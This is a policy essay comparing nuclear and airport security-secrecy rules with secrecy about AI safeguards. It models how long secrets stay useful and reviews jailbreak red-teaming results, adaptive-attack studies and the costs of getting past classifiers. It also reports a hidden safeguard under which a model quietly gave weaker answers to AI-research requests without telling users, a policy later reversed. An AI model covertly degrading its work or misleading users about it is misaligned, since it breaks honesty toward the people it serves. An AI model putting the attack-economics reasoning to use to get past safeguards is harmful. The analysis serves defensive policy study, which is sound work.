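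That conclusion is about research that makes AI more capable or easier to misuse, so it doesn't apply directly to information about AI safeguards. A developer can change its own classifier much more easily than society can change its habits. But the framework also tests for what it calls transferability, which is whether knowledge about a defence can be turned into an attack, and AI safeguards look vulnerable on this test. University of Washington researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news and can also detect it. They found that articles that had got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe took this as a reason not to make such a detector freely available.

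Disclosing the details of AI safeguards may therefore help both attackers and defenders a great deal. The details could help attackers more than they would for a cipher, but a safeguard is often easier to repair than a lock. Repair is harder when a jailbreak exploits something basic about how language models work rather than a superficial mistake, because closing one route then leaves many others open.

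### How long is a secret useful?

A simple model helps to compare these cases. Suppose that, on average, outsiders rediscover a secret detail *r* times a year and the defender replaces it *u* times a year. Like Rescorla's model, this one assumes that an old secret is as likely to come out next month as a new one. It makes the same assumption about replacement.

Suppose outsiders find the detail at a constant rate of r per year and the defender replaces it at a constant rate of u per year. If the two events are independent, the chance that the detail is still both secret and in use after *t* years is e^(−(r+u)t). The average time until it is found or replaced is therefore 1/(r + u) years, and the chance that outsiders find it before it is replaced is r/(r + u).

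The rates in the table are illustrative guesses. The guard-plan flaw is a blind spot that the layout of the site makes hard to remove. The detector weakness is an item that a checkpoint machine often misses. The monitoring threshold, which users never see, is the amount of suspicious activity that prompts a developer to review an account. The last column adds an insider leak once every two years on average, which changes the formula to 1/(r + u + 0.5).

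| Secret | *r* | *u* | Average useful life | Chance outsiders find it before replacement | Useful life with leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard-plan flaw | 0.02 | 0.1 | about 8 years | 17% | 19 months |
| Checkpoint detector weakness | 0.5 | 0.25 | 16 months | 67% | 10 months |
| Jailbreak of a public model | 6 | 6 | 1 month | 50% | 29 days |
| Unobservable monitoring threshold | 0.3 | 1 | 9 months | 23% | 7 months |

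For comparison, the curve Rescorla fitted to his data implies that people take about four years on average to find a software flaw, a rate of 0.25 a year. He thought the curve probably overestimated how quickly people find flaws. How fast outsiders rediscover the details of AI safeguards, and how fast developers replace them, are empirical questions.

The last column matters most for the nuclear and aviation rules, because locked cabinets, background checks and penalties mainly prevent leaks and do little to stop an outsider from working something out. With these numbers, preventing leaks keeps the guard plan secret for almost seven more years, the monitoring threshold for more than two more months, and the jailbreak for about one more day. A secrecy rule for AI would therefore do more to protect details that users cannot test than details they can.

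A secret that lasts only a short time can still be useful, because the developer may only need time for a repair. If a repair takes ten days on average, the upper end of the range Anthropic gives, and outsiders still rediscover the jailbreak six times a year, the secret is useful for less than nine days, but the chance that outsiders find the jailbreak before it is repaired falls from 50% to 14%.

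#### What the model leaves out

The rates of rediscovery and replacement affect each other. A developer that sees people using a jailbreak will hurry to fix it, so rediscovery speeds up replacement. AI may raise both rates. Tools for finding flaws also help defenders repair them, according to Schneier on Security, the blog of security specialist Bruce Schneier.

Disclosure can also speed up repair, by embarrassing the holder or bringing in outside help. Once outsiders have found a flaw, they can use it until the defender replaces it, which takes 1/u years on average. If the holder keeps quiet, the expected period of danger is the chance that outsiders find the flaw before it is repaired, r/(r + u), times 1/u. If the holder publishes, everyone knows at once, and the danger lasts until the faster repair is made. Publishing shortens the expected period of danger only if it makes repair more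 than 1 + u/r times as fast.

For the jailbreak, repair would have to be twice as fast. For the guard-plan flaw, it would have to be six times as fast, so the plant would need to remove in 20 months a blind spot that would otherwise last ten years. Repair would have to be about 4.3 times as fast for the monitoring threshold and about 1.5 times as fast for the detector. This calculation favours publication because it treats a month in which one criminal knows the flaw as being as bad as a month in which everyone does. But it also ignores other organisations with the same flaw, which might repair theirs if they knew.

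*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) studies the same trade-off for governments that hold information useful to terrorists, such as weaknesses in commercial nuclear plants. As Shevlane and Dafoe summarise it, the effect of disclosure depends on how likely the attackers are to know the information already and how well the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses.

The holder can also share the details with only the people who can help. In Anthropic's bug bounty, for example, testers report jailbreaks to the company, which can fix them before the public learns of them. This provides much of the benefit of outside scrutiny with less risk than publication.

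#### What secrecy costs a weak attacker

A single rate of rediscovery also hides large differences in attackers' skill, and these differences provide the strongest case for secrecy. Skilled attackers may find a weakness without help, and the least skilled may be unable to use it even after publication. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people between these groups, in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it.

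Many of the people who worry AI developers may be in that zone. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections against people with basic scientific training, who may not be good at jailbreaking. Suppose that experts rediscover a jailbreak six times a year on average, but a particular group of novices would do so only once in ten years. If the experts don't share it and the developer replaces the safeguard every two months, the novices have less than a 2% chance of finding the jailbreak before the next replacement.

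Secrecy also makes attackers work harder. The four people who beat Anthropic's public challenge needed 50 hours on average. With a published method, others might have needed only minutes. The extra attempts give account monitoring more chances to detect the attackers, so a secret that only slows people down can make another safeguard more effective.

Some evidence from software suggests that publication helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. After full disclosure, the risk of a first attack was higher, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets. The effect might be smaller for an AI model on the developer's own servers, where one repair protects everyone.

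All of this depends on experts keeping their discoveries private. Once one of them posts or sells a working jailbreak, novices no longer need to find one themselves. Shostack pointed out that it is hard to know how well the underground market for such information works, so a developer may believe a weakness is still secret when it is already for sale. Anthropic searches forums and black markets partly to find out whether this has happened.

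## How much can outsiders learn by probing a public model?

An outsider who probes a public AI model may learn that a safeguard exists, which requests it blocks and which it lets through, or how to get past it. These discoveries take very different amounts of skill and money. The main reason to think that the nuclear and aviation rules would achieve little for AI is that anyone with an account can send a public model thousands of requests and see the responses, but this argument treats the three discoveries as one.

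### Existence and boundary

Developers rarely hide that a safeguard exists. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model of its most capable class that the general public could use. When the model's classifiers flag a question about cybersecurity or biology as too dangerous, Anthropic's system sends the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user.

Finding the boundary takes more work, because each response shows only which side of it one request fell on. A patient user can still map it roughly, and developers disclose some of it. Anthropic published a detailed list of the harms that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are and are not meant to block. Probing can show where the classifiers' actual behavior differs from that list, which is what an attacker cares about most.

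The boundary may also vary between users. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could make the model refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as potentially high risk. Someone who sends hundreds of suspicious questions may therefore measure a stricter boundary than ordinary customers face, without knowing it.

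### A safeguard that users could not see

Under another safeguard present at launch, Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help, without telling the user, when it detected a request related to cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026).

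AI researchers and policy experts objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage", and some critics were safety specialists who usually side with Anthropic. The company apologised a day after the release and promised to make the safeguard visible.

Anthropic also explained its reasoning to developers, in a message that Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," the company wrote, and making them robust takes time. It said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly, and so release the model quickly with very few false alarms. Users can now see when a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8, and customers who connect their own software to the model receive a reason for each refusal.

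Anthropic was right that hiding a safeguard makes it harder to probe. Suppose an AI model gives a poor answer to 5% of requests for ordinary reasons. Out of 10,000 requests, about 500 would get poor answers for those reasons and three more because of the hidden safeguard. A user who blamed the safeguard for a poor answer would have less than a 1% chance of being right. Someone with a large set of test questions and known answers might still detect the safeguard, but far more slowly than by reading a refusal notice.

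The same reasoning explains the anger. An honest researcher who got a bad answer couldn't tell whether the model was weak or the safeguard had limited its answer, and so had reason to doubt every answer in that field. Keeping a safeguard's existence secret can at least spare honest users who never trigger it from this doubt. Here the company had announced the safeguard and kept secret only when it acted, so even people it never affected had to wonder whether it had changed their answers.

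The reversal also had a drawback. An Anthropic spokesperson warned that users might see more false alarms while the company refined its classifiers. A developer that gives probers a clear signal has to draw a wider boundary, which also catches people with legitimate questions.

### The price of a way past

FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has published the widest comparison of how hard it is to get past different companies' safeguards. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested the flagship models of four developers with the same attacks (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online communities. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced tester built another 500 by hand.

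The team then tried the attacks on harmful requests in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. They first tested each attack on eight requests per field. Attacks that worked on at least half went on to 24 more, and those that passed that round went on to the full set of 72. The team counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the full set in at least one field.

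| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

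FAR.AI gave the last figure in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The announcement also claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field, but the technical report does not support this. The report requires success in only one field. It also states that jailbreaks found at random tended to work in only one field, and that even the expert-built attacks produced no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

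Zero successes is weak evidence that a model has few weaknesses. If a share *p* of all possible combinations works, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the test makes a larger share unlikely. But the building blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. This estimate is rough because the sampling was not perfectly uniform. Still, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could each have many weaknesses that the test had little chance of hitting. Timm and colleagues say that passing does not make a model secure.

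The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they can be used to rank the models but not to estimate what someone starting from nothing would pay. The researchers checked whether answers were specific and relevant, not whether the instructions would work. The automated judges missed about 24% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers recognised and wrongly counted about 2% of failures as jailbreaks, so the jailbreak counts are probably too low.

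FAR.AI also left out every attack that adapts to the model's responses, because such attacks cost too much to run at that scale. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tests attacks of this kind on Anthropic's models. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, had one AI model attack others with 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from copyright to child exploitation. The first version, from June 2026, targeted Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

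Fixed attacks almost never worked. Of the 46,956 that Franco's software tried on each of the two older models, 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. An attacker who can see a refusal and try again does much better. The best adaptive attack succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. Most of its successes came within one or two rounds.

Fable 5 scored better in large part because it gave no answer to 44% of the attempts in the comparison, against 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that each model did answer, the adaptive attack succeeded about equally often, at 9.7% and 10.1%. The gap between the two models was widest in cybersecurity, one of the fields that Fable 5's classifiers cover, where the attack succeeded on 0.6% of requests to Fable 5 and 11.4% of requests to Opus 4.8.

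Franco concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable", which overstates a success rate of 5%. That rate is for single harmful answers, and somebody planning an attack may need many. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, a person who needed five answers would get all of them about once in three million tries. Weaknesses cluster, so an attacker's real odds are better, but the need for several answers is why developers worry most about universal jailbreaks. Franco also did not model the filters and monitoring around a model in everyday use, which would lower the rates.

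The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models with developers' cooperation, comes closer to measuring real expert effort by timing its own attackers. Xander Davies, who leads this red team, compared two models released six months apart in *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk. His team needed about ten minutes to break the first, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours to break the second. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, and vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested.

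The time needed to get past safeguards varies widely by topic and by model. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content, because the developer had focused its protections on biology. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

By May 2026 the team had got OpenAI's newest chatbot to provide hacking tips in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is roughly as long as the best-defended model took to break in the 2025 comparison. The similar times don't show that safeguards stopped improving, since the models and perhaps the subjects differed, and the attackers had improved too. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had announced an automated technique that generates universal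 jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's tests excluded this technique, so the two zeros in the table don't show that Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would withstand it.

### Is it really any user?

The claim that any user can get past a model's safeguards is close to true for the weakest models, at least if the user has the right software. About one in 16 of FAR.AI's random attacks was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about one in 56 was for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI says a person could find the building blocks of some of these attacks in about fifteen minutes of searching.

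Timm and colleagues usually adapted public methods rather than copying them, because developers tend to patch prompts that circulate widely. Their expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks 12 times as often as random attacks against Grok 4.5, and 26 times as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro. But expert and random attacks did well in the same fields on the same models. So unskilled probing may be enough to show where a model is weak, though turning that weakness into an attack that works nearly every time takes skill.

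Most people can't get past the safeguards on well-defended models. In Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, only about 1% of the people who beat the first question beat all eight. AISI's team, which does this work every day, still needs hours to get past such safeguards.

Money is less of an obstacle than skill. A criminal organisation or a foreign intelligence service could afford a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 even if it cost several times FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,000. Software is also starting to replace human skill. Franco used a freely available model as the attacker, and no human expert took part in the attacks. Anyone who obtains a good automated attacker can use much of its makers' knowledge, so the number of people who can rediscover a weakness will probably grow even if safeguards stay equally strong.

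The guess of six rediscoveries a year in the 1/(*r* + *u*) model is therefore probably too low for a team like AISI's, which can find a jailbreak in an afternoon, and much too high for a novice working alone.

The nuclear secrecy rules' test of what the public can easily discern works for a fence because everybody who drives past sees the same thing. What people can discern about an AI model depends on their skills, tools and budget. A weakness in Grok 4.5 that costs $58 to find is arguably easy to discern, and one in Fable 5 that takes specialists a working day is arguably not. A regulator who applied this test to AI would have to decide whose abilities count, and revise the answer as attack software improved.

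An attacker stopped by one company's safeguards can also move on to another company's model, as Timm and colleagues point out. Secrecy about Fable 5's classifiers protects the public less if a weaker system will give nearly the same help. A nuclear thief has no such easy substitute for a well-guarded plant.

### What requests alone do not reveal

Someone who finds a jailbreak has learned little about how the safeguard works. When a classifier blocks a request or lets it through, the result reveals at most one bit of information, so 100,000 requests reveal at most 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. Anthropic uses language models as classifiers, and even a small one usually takes up hundreds of megabytes. A prober could learn to predict some of a classifier's decisions this way, but could not recover its training data or threshold settings.

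A prober also can't easily tell which layer blocked a request. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of disallowed requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. Yet none of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks worked reliably on Sol. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but one likely explanation is that Sol's classifiers stopped much of what the model itself would have answered. OpenAI knows which part is weak, but an outsider sees only the combined result.

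An attacker with a working jailbreak may not need to know how the safeguards are designed. The design matters mainly to someone who wants to find another jailbreak quickly after the first is fixed. Keeping the design secret therefore helps slow down repeat attackers but does little to stop someone who already has a working jailbreak.

Some safeguards, like Swire's hidden camera, give the person probing them no response. One is offline detection, which OpenAI lists among its layers and uses to look for abuse after the fact. Even if the company later closes the account, the closure may follow weeks of activity and dozens of actions that could have prompted it, and a second attempt from a new account provides only one more ambiguous signal.

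Probing reveals less about a developer's response plans. When a jailbreak stops working, users can't tell whether the developer discovered it, bought it on a black market, or fixed it by accident while changing something else. They also can't see which weaknesses reported by others remain unfixed, or how many staff are on duty at weekends.

Outsiders may be wrong about whether a jailbreak has worked. SecurityWeek reported that soon after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic disputed a claim that someone had jailbroken it. Unlike users, the developer can compare a suspicious answer with what the model would say without its safeguards. A novice who asks for dangerous instructions also has no reliable way to know whether the reply is correct. Earlier research found that jailbreaks made models' answers worse, which would help defenders, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that this effect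 disappears as models become more capable.

People who find jailbreaks often choose to withhold some of the details. The nonprofit FAR.AI cut operational details from its public report and showed the full version to the developers. It also offers the full version on request to government bodies, safety institutes, AI developers and established security researchers, who must say what they want it for. This is a need-to-know rule that FAR.AI set for itself. The New York Times, whose article on AISI's work ran in The Star, agreed not to name an AI system that had given the institute's testers a recipe for a lethal mixture.

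### Airports are probed too

Supporters of the aviation rules can fairly reply that those rules have survived similar exposure. Millions of people walk through airport checkpoints, and any of them can watch the staff and see what sets off an alarm. Outsiders have also learned a good deal that the rules were supposed to protect.

In 2014, Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues published *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner*, a study of an X-ray scanner model that TSA had used at airports from 2009 to 2013. They bought one second-hand on eBay and, in the laboratory, were able to get guns, knives and simulated explosives past it. They concluded that the machine gave weak protection against attackers who adapt to it. They left a few details out of the paper so that it would not serve as instructions for someone without a machine to practise on.

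TSA itself caused a second disclosure. In 2009 it posted a screening manual on a government contracting website with black boxes over the sensitive passages, but anyone could copy the text underneath. A blogger noticed in December, months after the posting. The passages covered matters such as checkpoint equipment settings and whom staff could excuse from parts of the screening. TSA said the version was out of date and had never been in force, but copies spread online and the agency could not recall them. Watching a checkpoint would not have revealed all of this, just as probing a public model does not reveal its developer's review thresholds.

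In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons or explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests (about 96%). The news came from unnamed officials, and the government kept the details secret. The investigators may also have known more about checkpoints than most attackers would. Still, by these numbers, a checkpoint was far easier to get past than Fable 5.

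A failed attempt matters less to someone probing a public model than to someone testing an airport checkpoint. If each independent attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A person drawing attacks at random from FAR.AI's toolkit would need about 50 of them to have a 96% chance of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. About 47 of those attempts would fail, and the person would spend a little money and might lose an account. At the checkpoint, a single attempt had the same 96% chance of success. But a person rehearsing with a real weapon could not risk even one failure, and at ABC's rate, staff would have about a one in three chance of catching them over ten rehearsals.

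The table compares four settings. Its entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Target | Number of attempts | Cost | Risk of arrest | Speed of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI model | Thousands, unless the developer closes the account | Small for each request | Low for most users | Seconds, though the answer may be wrong |
| Airport checkpoint | Few with a real weapon, many by watching | A ticket | High after a failure | Minutes |
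| Scanner bought second-hand | Unlimited | The price of the machine | Very low | Minutes |
| Nuclear plant | Probably one | Weapons, vehicles, people | Very high, with a risk of death | None before the attack itself |

The second-hand scanner is the closest match to an AI model, since it allowed unlimited practice in private. Every customer of a public AI model gets something similar for the price of a subscription. But an AI developer can log every request and may notice the practice before it succeeds, whereas TSA could not watch the experiments on the scanner. Developers lose this advantage with open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own computers. Davies reported much less progress in protecting these models, because an attacker can change them directly and remove their guardrails.

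Outsiders can probe an airport's security more easily than a nuclear plant's, because airports have to let the public in, but less easily than a public AI model's. Aviation rules protect details that passengers can't see, such as detection limits, but not the visible parts of the checkpoint. The weakness of this approach, as the scanner study shows, is that scanners get sold and the protected details go with them.

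Outsiders have far less opportunity to test a nuclear plant's defences than to probe a public model. An attacker might buy the same type of motion sensor and practise on it at home, but could not buy a copy of the plant's layout, patrol times or response force. An outsider watching from the road can see the fence and some of the traffic, but would have to go to a particular door to learn how quickly armed guards would reach it. The NRC tests the guards' response by staging mock attacks, normally once every three years at each plant, and can share the detailed results only with people who have passed the required checks and need to know them.

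## How quickly does AI safeguard information go out of date?

Three years can pass between the NRC's mock attacks on a nuclear plant, and most of the plant's secret information stays accurate over that time because the walls, doors and alarm cables don't move. An AI developer can release a new model, retrain its classifiers and change their thresholds within a single year. Rules written for guard plans might therefore protect a good deal of AI safeguard information that no longer matters. Some of the information stays relevant for longer, though. Even if a prompt that got past a classifier last month no longer works, the weakness it exploited may persist in the next model.

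### Amendments and exercises at nuclear plants

Operators change their security plans more often than the NRC stages mock attacks on their sites. Under section 50.54(p)(2) of title 10, a reactor operator may change its plan without permission if the change doesn't make the plan less effective. Otherwise it needs a licence amendment first, as the NRC explains in its guidance for inspectors. The operator must report a change within two months, and under a procedure from the NRC (2021) inspectors check the date of the report and the effect of the change. The NRC applies the same test and deadline to sites that store spent fuel, but in June 2026 it proposed extending the deadline for those sites to 12 months.

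According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, inspectors completed 53 reviews of plan changes at power plants in 2025 and had no findings. Plans therefore probably change in most years, although the NRC does not give the number or size of the changes they reviewed.

The NRC used to stage a mock attack at each plant every eight years, and switched to every three years after September 2001, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). In 2005, Congress made three years the maximum interval by law. Between these exercises, plants run four tactical drills of their own each year, and every member of each guard shift takes part in a full exercise annually. Under the June 2026 proposal, the NRC would require two drills a year and a full exercise for each guard every three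 years.

A change in the assumed attacker can make a whole security plan out of date at once. The NRC uses the term "design basis threat" for its description of the attackers a plant must be able to repel. On 29 April 2003 it ordered plants to prepare for a revised version, and it finished approving their new plans on 29 October 2004, according to the NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009). The change took 18 months even though the September 2001 attacks were still recent.

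The public rule, the NRC's *Design Basis Threat*, followed in 2007. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* explains that, among other changes, plants now had to assume attackers might split into several teams and enter at several points. The NRC (2022) has since revised its detailed guidance on the threat, including the characteristics of the attackers, and its *Threat Assessment* page describes a staff review of the threat every 12 months.

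Nuclear details also go out of date, but at very different speeds. Operators can change a password in a minute and a patrol schedule in a day, but the location of a reactor building almost never changes. Operators seem to have the most trouble with software. Cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 findings that NRC inspectors made at power plants in 2025.

A nuclear secret's age is a poor guide to whether it still needs protecting. The Palisades plant in Michigan, which had closed, returned to operational status in August 2025, and the owners of two other closed plants, including the former Three Mile Island station, are preparing to restart them. An official could reasonably have released old drawings of a closed plant's defences because there was no longer a reactor to attack, but those drawings might help an attacker once the plant restarts.

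### Liquids, shoes and scanners

TSA can change airport procedures overnight. On 10 August 2006, after British police arrested a group planning to blow up transatlantic flights with liquid explosives, it banned almost all liquids from cabin bags. Within seven weeks it was allowing small bottles again, as it still did in 2025. The ban had to be public from the start because passengers needed to know what they could pack. But TSA had good reason to keep secret how well the checkpoint machines of the time could tell a liquid explosive from a drink, and that could change only with better machines.

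Other procedures last for decades. A passenger tried to set off a bomb in his shoe in December 2001, and TSA required passengers to take off their shoes from 2006 until July 2025.

The X-ray body scanner that researchers defeated in their laboratory was used at airports for about four years. It was withdrawn because its maker could not meet a privacy requirement from Congress, and some of the machines then went to jails and courthouses. A record of the scanner's blind spots was then out of date for TSA but still current for a jail that had just acquired one. The NRC's rule on corrected defects accounts for this problem, but TSA's training question about whether information is current does not, and a trainee could easily answer it for airports alone.

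### New models, retrained classifiers and moved thresholds

An AI developer can change its safeguards by releasing a new model, retraining a classifier used with the same model, or adjusting a threshold or policy. Each of these changes makes different information out of date.

Safeguard information goes out of date most when a developer releases a new model. The new model refuses different requests, knows more, and may be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two models released six months apart suggests that measurements can change a lot between releases. The developer may keep the same classifiers, monitoring and rules for vetting customers, so a document about those can stay accurate after a launch that makes every test result obsolete.

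Retraining a classifier doesn't change the model or its name, so a customer who uses Claude Fable 5 on Monday and again on Friday may get a different classifier without knowing it. Anthropic warns that Fable 5's classifiers might change in response to feedback or experience in use. The company says it can often adjust a classifier to a new jailbreak within one to ten days, so a two-week-old list of known gaps can be partly wrong.

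Moving a threshold may need no training. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests that look a little like dangerous ones, and calls this extra blocking the safety margin. It can widen or narrow the margin, and it made Fable 5's wider than earlier models'. The policy behind the threshold is also provisional. Anthropic blocks professional hacking work such as penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems, until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate. It also says it may add items to its list of prohibited uses or remove them.

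Anthropic's Claude models went through all of these changes in 2026.

| When in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| By February | Gave lower priority to reviewing conversations afterwards | Policy |
| April | Turned on the blocking classifiers for outside contractors | Coverage |
| June | Released Fable 5 | New model |
| One day later | Promised to make a hidden safeguard visible | Policy |
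| After the June suspension | Brought Fable 5 back with a retrained classifier | Classifier |
| Later in the year | Released Fable 5.1 | New model |

The April change fits none of the three kinds. Anthropic only needed to run its existing classifier, at its existing threshold, on the contractors' platforms. A secret document about the classifier's design would have been as accurate after the change as before, but no one could have learned from it whether the classifier was on.

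Information about safeguards can also go out of date without any action by the developer. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models would miss. When a competitor releases a better model, that model can find some of those flaws, so Anthropic has fewer flaws to block. Similarly, a change in the design basis threat can make a nuclear plant's defences inadequate even if the plant has not changed.

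Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and a jailbreak's rating can fall over time. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a real and very serious flaw in common logging software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate 0.

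### Which weaknesses survive an update

The argument that AI secrets expire quickly depends on updates removing old weaknesses. This is mostly true for specific prompts, since developers tend to patch the ones that circulate, and Franco's fixed attacks almost never worked.

Instructions for running an adaptive attack seem to stay useful through several model releases, while a list of the prompts the attack produced seems to lose most of its value quickly. Compared with its success rate on the older Opus 4.8, Franco's best adaptive attack did worse on Fable 5 but slightly better on Fable 5.1.

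Models from different companies also share weaknesses. FAR.AI randomly combined methods from a single, mostly public set and produced universal jailbreaks for models from both SpaceXAI and Google.

The same test produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also the best evidence that developers can block a whole family of methods. It is less clear how long such a defence lasts, now that the UK AI Security Institute has software that generates jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

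Anthropic accepts that some weaknesses will last. Under its draft scale, raters may raise the severity of a jailbreak if it exploits "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch". A model's ability to follow unusual instructions or take on a role is probably one such capability, because developers can't remove it without making the model much less useful.

Developers could test directly how long jailbreaks keep working by collecting those that beat one version of a safeguard and replaying them unchanged against the next, which would show how many individual prompts survive. An attacker could then spend a few hours varying the prompts that failed, to show how many classes of jailbreak survive. Developers keep records of reported jailbreaks and could run this test before every release.

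How long secrecy remains useful depends on whether the secret is a single prompt or the class of weakness behind it. Suppose a developer repairs a jailbreak after two months on average, and that after each repair attackers who understand the underlying weakness find a new variant with probability *q*. The developer then needs an average of 1/(1 − *q*) repairs before attackers stop finding variants. If *q* is 0.9, that means ten repairs over about 20 months, although each prompt lasts only two. Information about the class therefore goes out of date at a rate of 0.6 times a year, compared with 6 for individual prompts.

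A secret description of the class may still not last long, because outsiders can find the class too. If they rediscover it six times a year, the secret stays useful for an average of 1/(6 + 0.6) years, or just under two months, and outsiders end it in about nine cases out of ten. If the class is obscure and they find it only once in two years, the secret lasts about 11 months. These rates are guesses, like those in the earlier table, but they show that rediscovery can be a greater threat to the secrecy of a persistent weakness than the developer's own updates.

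A weakness sometimes persists because the old model is still in use. Flagged questions to Fable 5 went to the older Opus 4.8, and on cybersecurity Franco's attack succeeded far more often against Opus 4.8 than against Fable 5. A jailbreak for Opus 4.8 therefore remained somewhat useful after Fable 5 replaced it as the flagship, although the attacker would get help from a less capable model.

### When an old detail is safe to release

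If a secret loses its protective value sooner, the holder can release it sooner, and the public can scrutinize it with less harm to security. Under the earlier model's illustrative rates, if a developer replaces a safeguard six times a year on average, a jailbreak that exploits it has about a 0.2% chance of still working after a year, even if no outsider ever finds it. A monitoring threshold that changes once a year on average has a 37% chance of still being in use after a year. A blind spot in a guard plan that the plant takes ten years on average to remove has a 90% chance of still being there.

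One provision in the nuclear rules, the automatic expiry of protection for shipment schedules, suits information like the jailbreak. An AI developer could similarly stop protecting the text of a jailbreak after patching it, provided that the patch blocks more than that exact wording. It would also need to know that the prompt doesn't work on any older model still in service or on any competitor's model. It can easily check its own models, but to check other companies' models it would need their cooperation or would have to attack their products itself.

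Publishing old thresholds and classifiers requires more caution. A developer that publishes last year's threshold reveals something about this year's, because it probably adjusted the old number rather than starting again. A retired classifier may share most of its training data with its replacement, much as an old guard plan shares its posts with the new one.

After a developer fixes a jailbreak, people who used it still have the answers they got, and any harmful instructions among them still work. Secrecy is therefore most valuable in the short period between a jailbreak's discovery and its repair. This is a reason to judge an AI secrecy rule by how well it covers that period, even if it covers little afterwards.

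### Reviews of a system that has moved on

Documents that describe a safeguard also go out of date quickly, whether or not they are secret. Anthropic's February risk report covered Opus 4.6. Four months later, Anthropic was selling Fable 5, which had a different set of cybersecurity classifiers, so METR's review of part of the report applied to an older system. FAR.AI published its leaderboard in July with GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's flagship, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September. The first version of Franco's paper gave a success rate against Anthropic's newest model that was soon too low.

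A secrecy designation has the same problem. From the date on an SGI determination, later readers of a guard plan can work out roughly which version of the plant the official had in mind. For an AI safeguard, a date would help only if the document also gave the model version, the version of each classifier and the settings. Developers change classifiers and settings without announcing it. A reactor operator has two months to report a change in its plan, which is enough time for six repairs in a row at the slow end of Anthropic's range.

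Some errors in such a document are there from the day it is published. Anthropic's February report missed the contractors' platforms, and monthly reports would have repeated the mistake until somebody noticed the setting.

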